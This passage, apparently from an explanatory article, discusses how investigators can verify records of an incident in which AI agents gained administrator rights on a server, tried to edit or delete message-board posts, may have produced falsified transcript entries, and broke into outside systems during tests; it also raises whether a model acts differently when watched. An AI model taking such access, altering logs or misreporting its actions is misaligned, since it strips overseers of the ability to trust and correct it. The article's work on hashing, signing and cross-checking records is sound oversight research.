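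The message board needed protection from tampering more than the transcripts did, because it was on a server that the agents could write to. The agents gained administrator rights on the server on the morning of 13 July, and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July. METR thinks the agents probably did not alter the board, because it saw several try and fail to edit or delete messages, and saw none succeed. But it had no transcripts from the final week. If OpenAI had sent a hash of the board to a separate system every hour, investigators could now check the board's contents up to the last hash before the agents gained administrator rights.

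After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had signed 429 messages. Anyone can still check that those messages are unchanged, but they make up less than 1 per cent of the total, and a valid signature doesn't show that a message is true.

Comparing independent records is the best way to find false entries. Suppose B's transcript shows that it only looked up a supplier at 14:07, while the database's audit trail shows a deletion by B's account. At least one record is wrong, and B had no way to edit the database's log. Hugging Face's 17,000 events from the attack could be used to check OpenAI's transcripts in the same way, though the transcripts' missing times would make the matching laborious.

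How much a falsified entry harms a replay depends on what the investigator wants to repeat. According to METR, the agents could not see any results that were missing from their transcripts. The model therefore did receive the falsified result, and re-executing the next model call on it would be a fair test. But repeating the recorded commands would not restore the outside systems to the state that the real commands produced. Running every recorded action on a copy of those systems and comparing the results, as Canale and Soulis did in their simulated shop, would expose many such entries.

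### Records of Anthropic's agents

Anthropic's Claude has also broken into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and *Concrete Evaluations* suggests that the same experiments could help explain its behaviour. METR has employee-like access at Anthropic, so it may be able to select transcripts itself and measure from the start what is missing. At OpenAI, it could not search the company's systems and had to request each set of data, which is why its first two visits covered so little of the attack.

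METR's November assessment of AI-accelerated research at Anthropic does not show how complete the records of an attack would be. Even complete transcripts would allow only playback. To learn whether Claude would have held back if it had expected researchers to be watching, METR would have to run the same version of Claude on the recorded contexts, with the same safeguards switched off. If Anthropic sells that version, investigators can at least run it in its ordinary form until Anthropic retires it. If it was an internal model, Anthropic would have to make the same decision as OpenAI.
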